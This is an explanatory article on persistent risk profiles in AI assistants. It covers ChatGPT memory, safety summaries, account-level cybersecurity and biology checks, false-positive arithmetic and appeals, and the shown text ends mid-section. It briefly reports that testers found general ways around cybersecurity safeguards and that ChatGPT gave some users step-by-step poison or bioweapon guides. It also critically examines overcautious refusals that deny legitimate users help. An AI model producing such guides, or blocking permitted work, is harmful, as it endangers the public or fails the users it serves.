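# Risks of persistent user risk profiles in AI assistants with long-term memory

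## How AI assistants keep records about users, and how risk scores work

Early versions of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini started each conversation without information from earlier ones. All three now have memory, which is information an assistant stores about a user and can use to personalise its answers in later conversations. Their makers also keep records for safety, and some of these affect how cautiously an assistant treats a person. A record used in this way is a risk profile. It may be a written note, a score, or a count of flags. A flag is a single decision by an automated system that a message, person or case is suspicious.

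A risk profile can help an assistant recognise a threat that a single message doesn't reveal. If a user describes a plan to hurt a neighbour on Monday and asks how to find out a person's working hours on Thursday, the second message looks harmless without the first. But a profile can also count against a user who meant no harm. A novelist may spend a month asking about poisons for a book, and the record remains after they finish it. The harm depends on what the record contains, how long it lasts and whether the novelist can get it changed.

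### Memory in ChatGPT

The language model inside an assistant stays the same from one user's chat to the next, and the software around it supplies the memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026), a set of tests for errors that memory causes, describes the usual design. The software keeps a list of short statements about the user, for instance that the user is vegetarian, and inserts it into the text that the model receives at the start of a new conversation. The model then answers from both the list and the user's question. In this basic version the software always inserts the whole list, so a line about diet is present even when the user asks about tax.

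*Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement from OpenAI, describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The original, from April 2024, was a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to the list during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the entries went stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes up what seems useful without waiting for a request. The 2026 version builds the whole memory on that process and revises entries as time passes. After the trip, for example, it changes the entry to say that the user went to Singapore. OpenAI gives a mild example of the problem with stale entries, in which ChatGPT suggests takeaway food in Singapore to a user who has already gone home. An outdated note that someone is dangerous would need the same kind of revision, but the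 software would have no calendar date to go by.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes the profile ChatGPT kept on him. He had asked ChatGPT to put a dog in a pelican costume, and the picture came back with a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives. He then got ChatGPT to print its summary of him. Most of it concerned programming, cooking and pelicans, but it also recorded that his account was 237 weeks old and that, of his last 121 messages, 30 counted as "good interaction quality" and 9 as "bad interaction quality". Nothing in the printout explains what made an interaction bad or whether the count affected the answers he got. This is a single printout from a system that OpenAI has since replaced, but it shows that a profile built for personalisation can contain a tally of how the user behaves.

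Users can now see much of what ChatGPT remembers about them. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a memory summary that users can read and correct by typing in a text field or highlighting a passage. A "Sources" link under some answers lists the chats, files or memories that contributed. However, the summary can leave out details that OpenAI considers less relevant or unsuitable to include, and Sources may not list every factor behind an answer.

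Deletion is more complicated because the same fact can be stored in several places. ChatGPT keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, and stores it separately from the chat it came from, so deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the memory. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory and the original chat, and clear the fact from the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and any connected app such as Gmail. The table shows what each control does. Its entries come from that help page, except for the timing of chat deletion, which comes from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

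| What the user does | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves the account view at once; OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions | Any saved memory made from the chat |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log, for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The information at its source |
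| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it drew from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes, and memory stops | Past chats |

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users can open a temporary chat, which creates no memories, but OpenAI may keep the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

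### Records for safety

AI assistants use memory to tailor answers to the user. OpenAI also keeps notes about ChatGPT users solely for safety. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced these notes, called safety summaries, and described them as short, factual and time-limited. OpenAI has also restricted accounts based on how many suspicious requests they make. In June 2026, it said that under its account-level checks for cybersecurity and biology, a high volume of such requests could lead to temporary extra screening of everything the account sent.

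Personalisation memory, safety notes and flag counts differ most in what users can do about them. The memory settings control only personalisation memory, so turning it off does not disable the safety features that may use what OpenAI calls "limited, safety-relevant context" in rare, high-risk situations.

ChatGPT's age prediction includes a workable way to correct mistakes. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the topics of conversation, the hours of use and the age of the account. The estimate can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for years can be moved to the teenage one. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also describes the remedy. The user proves their age to an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or an identity document. OpenAI then lifts the restrictions, and the system makes no further predictions about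 that account. This works because people have documents that record their age, but they have none that could prove they are harmless.

OpenAI can block individual people who use its models through another company's app. The app's developer can send OpenAI a code for each user, called a "safety identifier". In guidance that was online in April 2026, OpenAI wrote that after a high-confidence violation, all future GPT-5 requests with that identifier would return an error, and that the company "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

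No AI laboratory is publicly known to give every user of its assistant a permanent score for how dangerous they are, though companies do not publish everything about their safety systems and may hold such scores privately. Two published practices come fairly close. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps "trust and safety classification scores" for up to seven years when its systems flag a chat as a violation of its rules. Anthropic ties those scores to the flagged chat or session and does not describe them as ratings of the user. Microsoft went further by scoring individual users. Its 2025 documentation for developers who build apps on OpenAI's models described an "abuse score" between 0 and 1 for each of an app's users, with a trend line showing how the score had changed. The developer receives the score and decides whether to slow down or suspend the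 user's access, and Microsoft recommends checking the score against other evidence first.

### From a score to a flag

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to have a specified bad outcome. Microsoft's tool, for example, ranks users by abuse risk, though it doesn't claim to give an exact probability. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024), which announced the tool, explains the calculation. Several automated systems, some of them small classifiers and some large language models, look for different types of harmful content in a user's requests, and the tool takes a weighted combination of their results. It then flags either every user above a chosen threshold or the N users with the highest scores. The second method flags N people even if all of them are harmless, whereas a threshold flags nobody if no one scores above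 it.

To build or test a risk score, developers need a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as an arrest or a child's removal from home. An AI company seldom has a good label because it has the user's messages but rarely learns what the user did after closing the app. The closest available label may be a reviewer's decision that a chat broke the rules, which describes the chat rather than what the user did afterward.

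Even a good label may be missing for the people who matter most. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, which arises when an outcome can be observed only for people who were treated in a certain way. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant would commit another offence on release only if the judge releases them. Similarly, when an assistant refuses a request, nobody learns what the user would have done with the answer. The company cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it stopped a crime or turned away someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a chemistry teacher.

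The base rate is the share of a population that has the outcome being predicted, and the false positive rate is the share of people without that outcome whom the system flags. When the base rate is very low, even a tiny false positive rate can mean that most of the people flagged don't have the outcome.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 pose a real risk, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. An automated check reviews every account once a month. It catches 90 percent of the real cases (90 people) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else (about 1,000 people). Only about one in twelve of the roughly 1,090 flagged users is a real case, even though the check correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless users.

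A stricter threshold would produce fewer false positives but miss more dangerous users. Suppose it cut the false positive rate to 0.01 percent but caught only 60 percent of the real cases. The service would then flag about 160 people, 60 of them correctly, and miss 40 dangerous users instead of 10.

Wrong flags accumulate over repeated monthly checks. If a harmless user has a 0.999 chance of getting through each check and the errors are independent from month to month, the chance of at least one wrong flag in n months is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Over 36 months that is about 3.5 percent, or roughly 35,000 in every million harmless users. The number still under suspicion at the end of the three years depends on when the flags expire.

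| How long a flag lasts | Harmless users under a flag at month 36 | Real cases under a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | about 1,000 | 90 |
| 3 months | about 3,000 | almost 100 |
| 12 months | about 11,900 | 100 |
| No expiry | about 35,400 | 100 |

Under these assumptions, keeping flags for three months provides nearly all the benefit, because a real case missed by one check is caught by the next. Keeping them longer mostly adds harmless people to the flagged group. The argument for longer retention depends on people who give a single clear sign of danger and then no others, since the system would miss them once their flags expired. The table does not include such people.

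It also leaves out repeated errors about the same people. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since whatever made a nurse's questions about overdoses look suspicious in March will probably make them look suspicious in April. In the extreme case, the check would flag the same 1,000 harmless people every month. The total would never grow to 35,000, but expiry wouldn't help those 1,000 because a new flag would replace each old one. Waiting for a second flag before acting also works poorly when errors repeat. Only about 620 harmless users would collect two or more flags in three years if errors were independent, but in the extreme case all 1,000 would have two by the second month.

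### Three ways to fail, and where to look for them

A long-lived risk profile could go wrong in three ways. The first is a ratchet, where a score or restriction increases more easily than it decreases. For example, a count might go up with each flag but never come down in quiet months. The second is entrenched error, where an early mistake persists because later decisions build on it. This can happen through a feedback loop, in which a score changes how a person is treated and that treatment produces data that changes the score. A wrongly flagged user might meet more refusals, reword their questions to get around them, and so look evasive at the next check. The third is resistance to correction. The person may not know the record exists, the staff who answer complaints may lack the power to change it, or a correction may reach one copy and miss the others.

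No one can settle these questions by studying assistants alone, because those with long-term memory are too new and their makers publish too little about outcomes. Child welfare agencies and criminal courts have used risk scores for much longer. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a score helps staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Courts in many parts of the United States use scores to help decide who waits for trial in jail. In both fields, researchers have compared the scores with what later happened to people and with what the officials who saw the scores decided.

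The comparison is imperfect, and some of the differences make an assistant's scores less risky while others make them more so. The stakes are usually lower with an assistant. A wrong score can contribute to a parent losing a child or a defendant losing a job, while a wrong flag in ChatGPT more often means a slow answer or a refusal. But missing a user who is about to attempt suicide can be as grave as any mistake in child welfare. A court scores a defendant once or a few times, whereas an assistant can reassess a user with every message, so errors can accumulate faster, but can also be corrected faster if the system is designed to allow it. An assistant also has much more data. A county has scattered records of a family's contact with public services, while an assistant may have years of a person's questions in their own words, including jokes, fiction and questions asked for a friend.

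In child welfare and in court, a risk score normally goes to a person who knows something else about the case and can override the score's recommendation. An AI assistant can apply a flag within seconds without anyone reviewing it, and this difference should worry users most. If records are hard to correct even when a trained person reviews the score before a decision is made, there is little reason to expect an automatic system to do better unless its makers build in expiry dates and appeals.

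## ChatGPT's safety summaries

A safety summary carries a warning sign from one ChatGPT conversation into later ones. When OpenAI announced the system on May 14, 2026, it covered suicide, self-harm and harm to other people. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, but it has not published how long or described a way to appeal against one.

Earlier work focused on how ChatGPT responds to distress as it appears. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes to the default model, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, OpenAI acknowledged that its model's safety performance could worsen as a conversation went on. Danger spread across separate chats is even harder to recognise,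 because the model may have no information from the earlier ones.

### How a note changes a later answer

When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about it. OpenAI has not named the model or published the threshold for writing a note. It consulted psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in suicide prevention and in forensic psychology, which deals with crime and violence. They advised on when the model should write a note, how much of the earlier context matters and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

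ChatGPT can use a safety summary in a later conversation if the summary is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. The aim is to refuse only the unsafe part of a request and help with the rest.

Suppose a man writes on Sunday that his family would be better off without him. On Wednesday he opens a new chat and asks how soon a life insurance policy pays out after a death. Without the earlier message, the best reply is a plain explanation. If ChatGPT has a note about Sunday's message, it can ask whether he is safe and give him the number of a crisis line before it answers.

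The note lasts for "a limited time," which could mean a week or a year. The difference matters a great deal to anyone the note wrongly describes, as does whether a later conversation can renew it. If the model that writes the notes treated a rephrased question as a new warning sign, a feedback loop could keep a mistaken note in use past its original expiry date. Nobody has reported this happening, but OpenAI has not published a rule that would prevent it.

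### The case for remembering danger

A safeguard that considers one conversation at a time is easy to get around. A user who is refused can open a new chat and ask again without the remarks that led to the refusal. People in distress may also leave out such remarks, without meaning to hide anything, because they start a new chat for each question.

Ordinary memory could carry the warning into later conversations, but users can switch it off, and a line about suicidal thoughts in a personalisation profile could affect answers about holidays or recipes. A separate note that ChatGPT uses only in serious cases, and that OpenAI later deletes, is less intrusive than a line in that profile or letting the model search a user's whole chat history for danger.

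OpenAI was also under pressure to act. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports several lawsuits from families who allege that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to or encouraged harm to their children, which OpenAI disputes. Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have also sued, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in their children's deaths or injuries. These allegations don't establish that a note would have prevented any of the deaths, but they help explain why a company might prefer too many warnings to too few.

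That preference is easy to defend when the warning leads to a light response, such as adding a crisis line. The crisis line may save a life, and a reader who doesn't need it loses only a few seconds. The preference is harder to defend when ChatGPT withholds information. A man caring for his dying mother at home may need the same facts about morphine that ChatGPT would keep from someone at risk of suicide. The system's value therefore depends on how often the notes are right and how strongly ChatGPT reacts to them.

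### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI built conversations that imitated high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It published separate results for danger that emerged within one long conversation and danger spread over several. The multi-conversation results come from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

| Where the signs appeared | Improvement, suicide and self-harm | Improvement, harm to others |
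|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50 percent | 16 percent |
| Across several conversations | 39 percent | 52 percent |

The large improvement in cases of harm to others that span conversations fits the argument for the notes. Questions about a person's routine or a weapon can have many innocent explanations, but an earlier threat rules most of them out.

However, OpenAI did not publish the success rates behind these percentages. If 52 percent is a relative improvement, ChatGPT might have gone from 20 safe responses in every 100 to about 30, which would leave most of the dangerous conversations mishandled, or from 60 to about 91, which would leave few. A rate that rose by 52 percent cannot have started above about 66 percent, or it would have passed 100. ChatGPT must therefore have mishandled at least a third of the harm-to-others tests before the change and, by the same reasoning,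 at least 28 percent of those on suicide and self-harm. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these minimums would be higher. The test cases were deliberately difficult, but the results suggest that the gap was real.

All the tests in the table involved danger, so a model that treated every user as a possible killer would have scored perfectly on them. To check whether the notes made ChatGPT worse in everyday use, OpenAI compared ordinary conversations with and without them, and users had no meaningful preference between the two sets of responses. This is reassuring for most people, but it is weak evidence about the few who have a mistaken note. They would barely affect an average over everyday chats, since ChatGPT is supposed to ignore the notes in such chats anyway. A more informative test would examine how ChatGPT responds when harmless people who have notes ask about medicines or weapons.

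OpenAI also assessed the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. It did not publish the spread of the scores or say whether people or models gave them. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that about two thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The difference matters because a note with the lowest score could contain an invented threat.

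### How many notes could be wrong

A note can be wrong, for instance if it attributes a fictional character's threat to the user. It can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT how to help her suicidal brother, and a week later asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller for her back. A note that she had discussed suicide and was worried about an attempt would be true, and might get a perfect score for factuality. But it could lead ChatGPT to withhold the dose even though she was never in danger.

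OpenAI's figures omit the share of harmless users who get a note and the share of all notes that concern harmless people. The rough calculation in the table shows why both matter. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) gives OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, or 1.2 million of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. OpenAI has published no comparable estimate for people planning violence, so the table assumes 1 in 100,000. It also assumes that the system writes a note for 90 percent of the people with real signs and wrongly writes one for 0.1 percent of everyone else.

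| | Suicidal planning | Planned violence |
|---|---|---|
| People with real signs in a week | 1,200,000 | 8,000 |
| Correct notes | 1,080,000 | 7,200 |
| Mistaken notes | about 799,000 | about 800,000 |
| Share of notes that are correct | about 57 percent | about 1 percent |

With the same error rate, more than half of the notes about suicide would be right and almost all of the notes about violence would be wrong. For even half of the violence notes to be right, the system could wrongly write a note about only one in roughly 110,000 harmless users. The real system may be that accurate, and it may also be much more selective than this example assumes, since OpenAI describes the situations it is meant for as rare. But outsiders cannot check this without an error rate.

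The estimate of 1.2 million is also limited because it is based on what people wrote. Without good data on what they did afterwards, OpenAI can compare a note only with the conversation it came from or with an expert's reading of that conversation.

### What users can see and change

Users cannot stop ChatGPT from using earlier conversations for safety purposes by turning off memory or opening a temporary chat. The "Unpersonalized" setting for temporary chats stops ChatGPT from using memories, custom instructions and plugins, but according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may still use information from prior conversations for limited safety and security purposes.

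OpenAI's instructions for correcting what ChatGPT remembers apply to personalisation. They include no way to read, correct or delete a safety summary, and OpenAI doesn't explain there whether deleting the original chat also deletes the summary. Users can ask for a copy of their data, but OpenAI does not specify whether the copy includes safety summaries. The woman with the painkiller question would see only an oddly cautious answer. She could reasonably assume that ChatGPT is cautious with everybody, and so never learn that there was anything to correct.

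OpenAI has a good reason not to let users turn off notes about violence, since the people who most need watching would be the first to do so. Letting them read the notes could also teach them which remarks to avoid. Both reasons are weak for notes about suicide and self-harm, where the person described is the one OpenAI wants to protect. Telling a user that ChatGPT has noted their suicidal thoughts, and letting them correct a mistake, would reveal little that a dangerous person could exploit. It might upset someone in a crisis, so OpenAI would need to choose the timing carefully. Even for notes about violence, OpenAI could let users ask a trained reviewer to check for errors without letting the users read the notes.

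### From a flag to a ban or a police referral

A safety summary affects what ChatGPT says. OpenAI uses a separate process, involving human reviewers, to decide whether someone may keep using ChatGPT and whether to contact the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two weeks before OpenAI announced safety summaries, describes the steps in that process.

Automated systems look for signs of harmful activity in what users write and do. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and software that compares files with known harmful ones. When they flag a conversation or an account, trained staff review it along with the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority or pass the case on for closer examination. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI disables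 the account. It may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

OpenAI introduced this human review because automated systems can pick up signs of concern without fully capturing what a person meant. The same limitation applies to the model that writes safety summaries, yet OpenAI describes no human check before a note affects an answer. OpenAI could defend using an unchecked note by arguing that a cautious answer does less damage than a ban and that a person in danger cannot wait for a reviewer. Neither argument explains why nobody should check the note afterwards.

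Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says that the company "may" tell users why it took an enforcement action and "may" reassess the action if they object, and that it reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI also considers past violations when it decides on a penalty, so an unchallenged mistaken finding could make the next penalty harsher. The appeals process covers enforcement actions, and it is unclear whether a guarded answer from ChatGPT counts as one. OpenAI has not said whether its reviewers can read safety summaries. If they can, a mistaken note in a summary could contribute to a ban even though the user could not appeal the note itself.

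OpenAI is testing a system for some business customers that flags problems without showing staff the content. *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes how software examines a customer's requests and sends OpenAI a signal if it finds a problem. A customer who wants to appeal can investigate using its own records and choose what to share. This protects privacy, but OpenAI's reviewers cannot check the flagged content for an innocent explanation unless the customer provides it.

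Staff investigate the most serious cases further, assessing the overall danger against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A user does not have to name a target, a method and a time for a case to qualify. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim that the referrals were disrupting violent plots. In one, authorities in Brazil accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers.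 OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and banned him from approaching his son.

If the accusation is true, the case is a good argument for looking at a user's conduct over weeks. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. That objection has some force whether or not he is guilty, because a violent sentence can read very differently if ChatGPT had just proposed a crime story. Any shortened record, including a safety summary, can lose context in the same way.

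The review process can miss danger as well as exaggerate it. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and triggered no alerts. The alerts may have a higher threshold than the notes, but the result suggests that OpenAI's systems may not reliably recognise even explicit signs.

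### Stricter rules since October 2026

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced further measures against violence, to begin within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that someone could misuse. This has the same effect as a safety summary, whether or not OpenAI uses the summaries to do it. OpenAI did not define a warning sign or say how recent the chats must be.

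Under the new rules, ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) notes that these measures apply to users of all ages. To apply the rule, OpenAI has to count the chats that ChatGPT ended. If that count never reset, endings many months apart could add up to a pause. If a war novelist had one chat ended in January and another in June, whether the two together led to a pause would depend on when the first one stopped counting, which OpenAI has not published.

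Another of the October measures needs no record about the user. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of their age or reason for asking. It will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker obtained weapons, but people can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities. Historians lose some useful answers under this rule, but nobody gets a worse answer because of a mistaken note. The rule works for a narrow subject where few people need the details. A similar rule for medicines or kitchen knives would deprive millions of people of ordinary help, so the case for distinguishing between users is stronger there.

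OpenAI has promised to publish a community safety report every six months, including data on how well its safeguards work. It plans to release the first one, covering July to December 2026, early the following year. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing how many chats it ends or how many accounts it bans. The number of safety summaries, and the share that reviewers later judged mistaken, would be more useful than either figure for judging whether the summaries are safe to rely on.

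OpenAI said in May that it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. It has not announced that it will extend safety summaries to those subjects. In June it introduced account-level checks for them instead.

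## OpenAI's account-level checks for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI introduced its account-level checks in June 2026 with the preview of GPT-5.6. The checks add screening when enough of an account's requests look risky, even if each one has an innocent explanation.

For most users, the restriction probably means slower answers for a short time. But new flags can extend it, so someone whose job keeps producing them, such as a security tester or a virologist, could remain restricted for months.

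### What triggers a check

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage screening of individual requests. A fast classifier identifies conversations about cybersecurity or biology. A second model, trained for safety reasoning, then classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. In Sol and Terra, additional classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer for further review. The user sees a notice about additional safety checks, followed by either the answer or the message "This content can't be shown."

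OpenAI also said in its June help page that the additional checks could run on everything an account sent to Sol or Terra if the account had recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that the automated systems considered potentially risky. This would apply in both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A week of security work in Codex could therefore slow down ChatGPT's answer to a question about a recipe.

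The checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them, so OpenAI gave no single duration. A user could click the thumbs-down button to report a mistake, but this did not lift the checks immediately. If OpenAI repeatedly blocked a harmless request, the user could write to support with the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Users could also resend the request to Luna, a weaker model that did not use these checks.

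OpenAI has since shortened the page. The newest version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. It still explains why an answer may be slow or blocked and how to contact support. It no longer mentions the account-level trigger, the rule on extensions or the limits of the thumbs-down button, but it does not say that OpenAI has dropped any of them. If the trigger is still in use, users can no longer learn from the page that their earlier work may be slowing down current answers.

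OpenAI still describes some form of account-level enforcement in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable model. An account that crosses certain risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, withdraw the most advanced cybersecurity or biology features, or suspend or ban it. Astra also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts "assessed as higher risk". That assessment is a risk profile, but OpenAI has not published what it contains or how long it lasts.

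### The case for looking at the whole account

A record that spans many requests is especially useful here because a serious attack takes many steps. OpenAI expects hacking with a model's help to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and someone trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated help with failed experiments.

Filters for single requests also miss some cases. On a deliberately difficult test set, the system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found general-purpose ways around the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

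Suppose an attacker sends ten dangerous requests to a filter that catches 80.6 percent of such requests, with independent errors. The chance that at least one gets through is about 88 percent. But the filter would also catch about eight, leaving a clear record on the account. The best argument for account-level checks is that they use this record.

The possible harm is also growing. During testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working attack on it within 12 hours. In biology, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some users who asked for such recipes got step-by-step guides. OpenAI employees said a high school biology student could have followed the guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts.

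OpenAI has not published the share of harmless accounts that come under account-level checks. It reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase improves safety without knowing how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

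A trigger based on volume also penalises heavy use. If the system wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless security questions, someone who asks 10 a week will get a false flag about every ten weeks, while a professional who asks 1,000 a week will get about ten a week. OpenAI has not said whether it adjusts for how much an account is used.

### The rules for developers

OpenAI has separate rules for API developers on cybersecurity and on biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that a developer can temporarily lose access and can ask support to restore it before seven days have passed. Under OpenAI's biology guidance, a developer who receives a warning usually has seven days to stop the risky requests before losing access.

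| | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests pass a threshold | OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access | OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning |
| Meaning of the seven days | How long the restriction lasts | Usual time before OpenAI withdraws access |
| Action against one user of an app | Temporary loss of access, after human review and warnings | Delayed answers, or a block after a high-confidence violation |
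| Correction | Appeal to support | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual |

OpenAI can restrict a single user of an app only if the developer sends a safety identifier for that person. Without one, a user's requests can cause the whole organisation to lose access, so developers have a strong reason to send identifiers. Doing so protects the app's other users from losing access. It also lets OpenAI attribute risky behaviour to individuals who signed up with a different company and may not know that OpenAI is involved.

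OpenAI's cybersecurity rules are better designed for correcting mistakes than its biology rules. They include a human review, a warning, an end date and an appeal, although OpenAI describes the human review only for restrictions on individual users. Of these four safeguards, OpenAI mentions only the warning in its biology rules.

### Trusted Access

A request's wording often does not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer trying to fix the flaws or a criminal trying to exploit them. Trusted Access, which OpenAI launched in February 2026, lets security professionals verify their identity to face less friction when making such requests. OpenAI also considers the intended use and the risk.

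The programme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak and offers approved users two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol demonstrated that a flaw was exploitable in 5 percent of tasks without Blue and 90 percent with it.

Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue. An individual must be at least 18, live in a supported region, pay for an eligible plan and turn on stricter account security. They also need an approved physical security key, and a passkey stored on a phone does not count. If the identity check fails, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it.

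Red is open only to approved businesses, and individuals cannot currently apply. OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only for Red users, so an independent researcher who meets every requirement for Blue still gets the standard restrictions on both models. In biology, OpenAI offers Trusted Access to vetted organisations, so a scientist generally needs an eligible employer or university to get access.

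Approval does not switch off every safeguard, and OpenAI has not said whether approval protects an account from account-level checks. Users can also lose approval through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that it would restore their access.

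### What is known about false positives

In the Astra system card, OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It has published no count of such cases, and individual examples come mostly from complaints on its developer forum.

In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, the forum user sergeykomlev describes building a tool to export account records from the user's own software. About a day after Codex finished the code, the user received a warning for "Cyber Abuse". The user appealed and lost, and OpenAI did not say which request caused the warning or which rule it broke. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter attributes a ban to having pasted in the résumés of candidates for security jobs. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber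 Abuse” Warning Email* describes a warning that followed work on ordinary web pages.

Other users complain about Trusted Access. An immunology PhD student writes in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that registering did not help an individual researcher. *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* describes the same problem. Approved users report a deactivated account in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* collects reports of verification stalling despite earlier approval.

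Nobody outside OpenAI can check these complaints. People who had misused ChatGPT would also have reason to call their warnings mistaken, and satisfied users rarely start a thread, so the posts cannot show how often OpenAI is wrong. Most of the posts also concern warnings and bans, which are more serious than an account-level check. Still, they show why a mistake would be hard to correct. A user who gets a warning can request a review through OpenAI's appeal link, but it is difficult to argue against a decision without knowing which request led to it.

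OpenAI has also suspended accounts by accident. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) summarises a June incident that wrongly locked some users out for 2.8 hours, but does not indicate that the cybersecurity or biology checks caused it.

### How long a temporary restriction can last

A simple model illustrates what can happen when new flags extend a restriction. OpenAI has not published the real parameters, so the model does not estimate what happens in ChatGPT. Suppose false flags arrive at random at an average rate of r per day, and a restriction ends only after W days without one.

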